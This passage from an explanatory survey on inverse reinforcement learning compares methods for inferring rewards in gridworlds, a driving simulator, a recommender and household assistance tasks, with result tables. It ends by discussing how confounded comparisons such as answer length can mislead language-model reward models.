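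*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) suggests that a neural network is not always the best choice. Its method bases a cell's reward on the distance between the cell's features and an ideal set of features that the learner has to find. An ordinary squared distance adds up the differences one feature at a time, so it cannot make one object's value depend on another's. In a curved (hyperbolic) space, the differences interact without additional weights. On a 32 by 32 Objectworld with 50 objects, the two hyperbolic versions had lower regret than a weighted sum, an ordinary distance and a neural network. They also did better on four layouts with the objects moved.

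The paper then applied the methods to the paths of 26 visitors in a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits. The more strongly curved version predicted the paths best, using 15 parameters compared with the network's 1,601. The interactions it found between exhibits correlated with which ones visitors tended to approach on the same visit (0.52, p = 0.003). But the test set had only four paths, and nobody knows the visitors' true rewards. In both settings, the methods learned how to combine measurements the researchers had chosen, mostly distances to objects, so they could not recover anything that wasn't measured.

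Tran and colleagues go further and give the learner no reward features. Their method uses the behaviour of many agents with different preferences in the same environment. It assumes that a few shared patterns can explain the differences in their behaviour, finds those patterns, and describes each agent by how strongly it follows each one. The method can then estimate an agent's reward in places that only other agents have visited. These patterns are not the hidden features. The true reward had four features, but in the grid and the driving simulator the estimates kept improving as the number of patterns rose above four, probably because planning turns a simple reward into more complicated behaviour.

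### From grids to larger problems

Tran and colleagues tested the same methods in three environments: the four-room grid with coloured objects, a driving simulator and a simulated recommender system. The table shows how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones in states that an agent had not visited itself. Every test had eight agents with 500 decisions each.

| Method | Grid | Driving | Recommender |
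|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Sorting agents into four groups | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| GenPQR, each agent separately | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The same method did best in the grid and in the other environments, but the second-best method changed, and scores in the grid were a poor guide to scores in the other environments. The grid was also the hardest environment for the best method. Agents in the grid saw only part of the map and rarely collected rewards, so a small grid is not necessarily an easy test.

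Tran and colleagues also used the recommender to test what happens when users have to change their behaviour. They made each user's favourite topic appear less often, which pushed users into unfamiliar states. For every additional 10% of time spent in these states, the policies from GenPQR and IQ-Learn lost about 17 percentage points of the best possible return. The policies from the shared patterns showed no measurable loss.

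Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train small language models to infer what a person is trying to do, so that a helper can assist. They compare a grid with a simulated household. The models learn goals rather than reward weights, but the training signal resembles IRL because a model earns more reward when its guesses make the person's actions more probable. In the grid, the person wants to bring together two coloured blocks. In the household, the person does chores such as setting a table, and the helper sees only part of the scene. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for the two settings, so the results show whether the method works in both, but not whether a model trained in one works in the other. The table shows how much faster the person finished with help.

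| Model | Grid | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (4 billion parameters) before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Small model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

Training helped by a similar amount in both settings, but the comparison with larger models differed. In the grid, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash (both since superseded) changed their guesses so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked up a block. In the household, Gemini 3 Flash nearly matched the trained model. It also did about as well in a test with 12 real people, with a speedup of 23.4% compared with 19.7% for the trained model (p = 0.24). The grid results alone would have suggested that general models were useless for this kind of help.

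Both studies suggest that gridworld experiments can show whether an idea improves on a simpler method, but not how large the improvement will be elsewhere or which competing method will come closest. Even this may be optimistic, because there are only two studies and researchers are more likely to publish results from a larger environment when their method works there.

The reward models used to train language models have less in common with these grids. People compare two answers to the same request, and a neural network learns a score that makes their choices probable. The usual formula is the noisily rational one with two options. The reward is often still linear, in the sense that the score is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers from the network's last layer. But training sets the numbers and their weights together, and none of the numbers has a name like "mud". There are no ground-truth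 weights, so nobody can calculate the teaching risk or the regret. Developers can check whether the model agrees with people on new comparisons, but this will not reveal mistakes that the new comparisons share with the training data.

Suppose the longer answer was also the more accurate one in every comparison. Length and accuracy would be like mud and cliff cells that always coincide, and no one could tell from the comparisons which one people wanted. In a grid, the experimenter could detect this with the rank test and fix it by moving the mud. With a reward model, someone would first have to suspect that length mattered, and then collect comparisons in which the shorter answer is more accurate.
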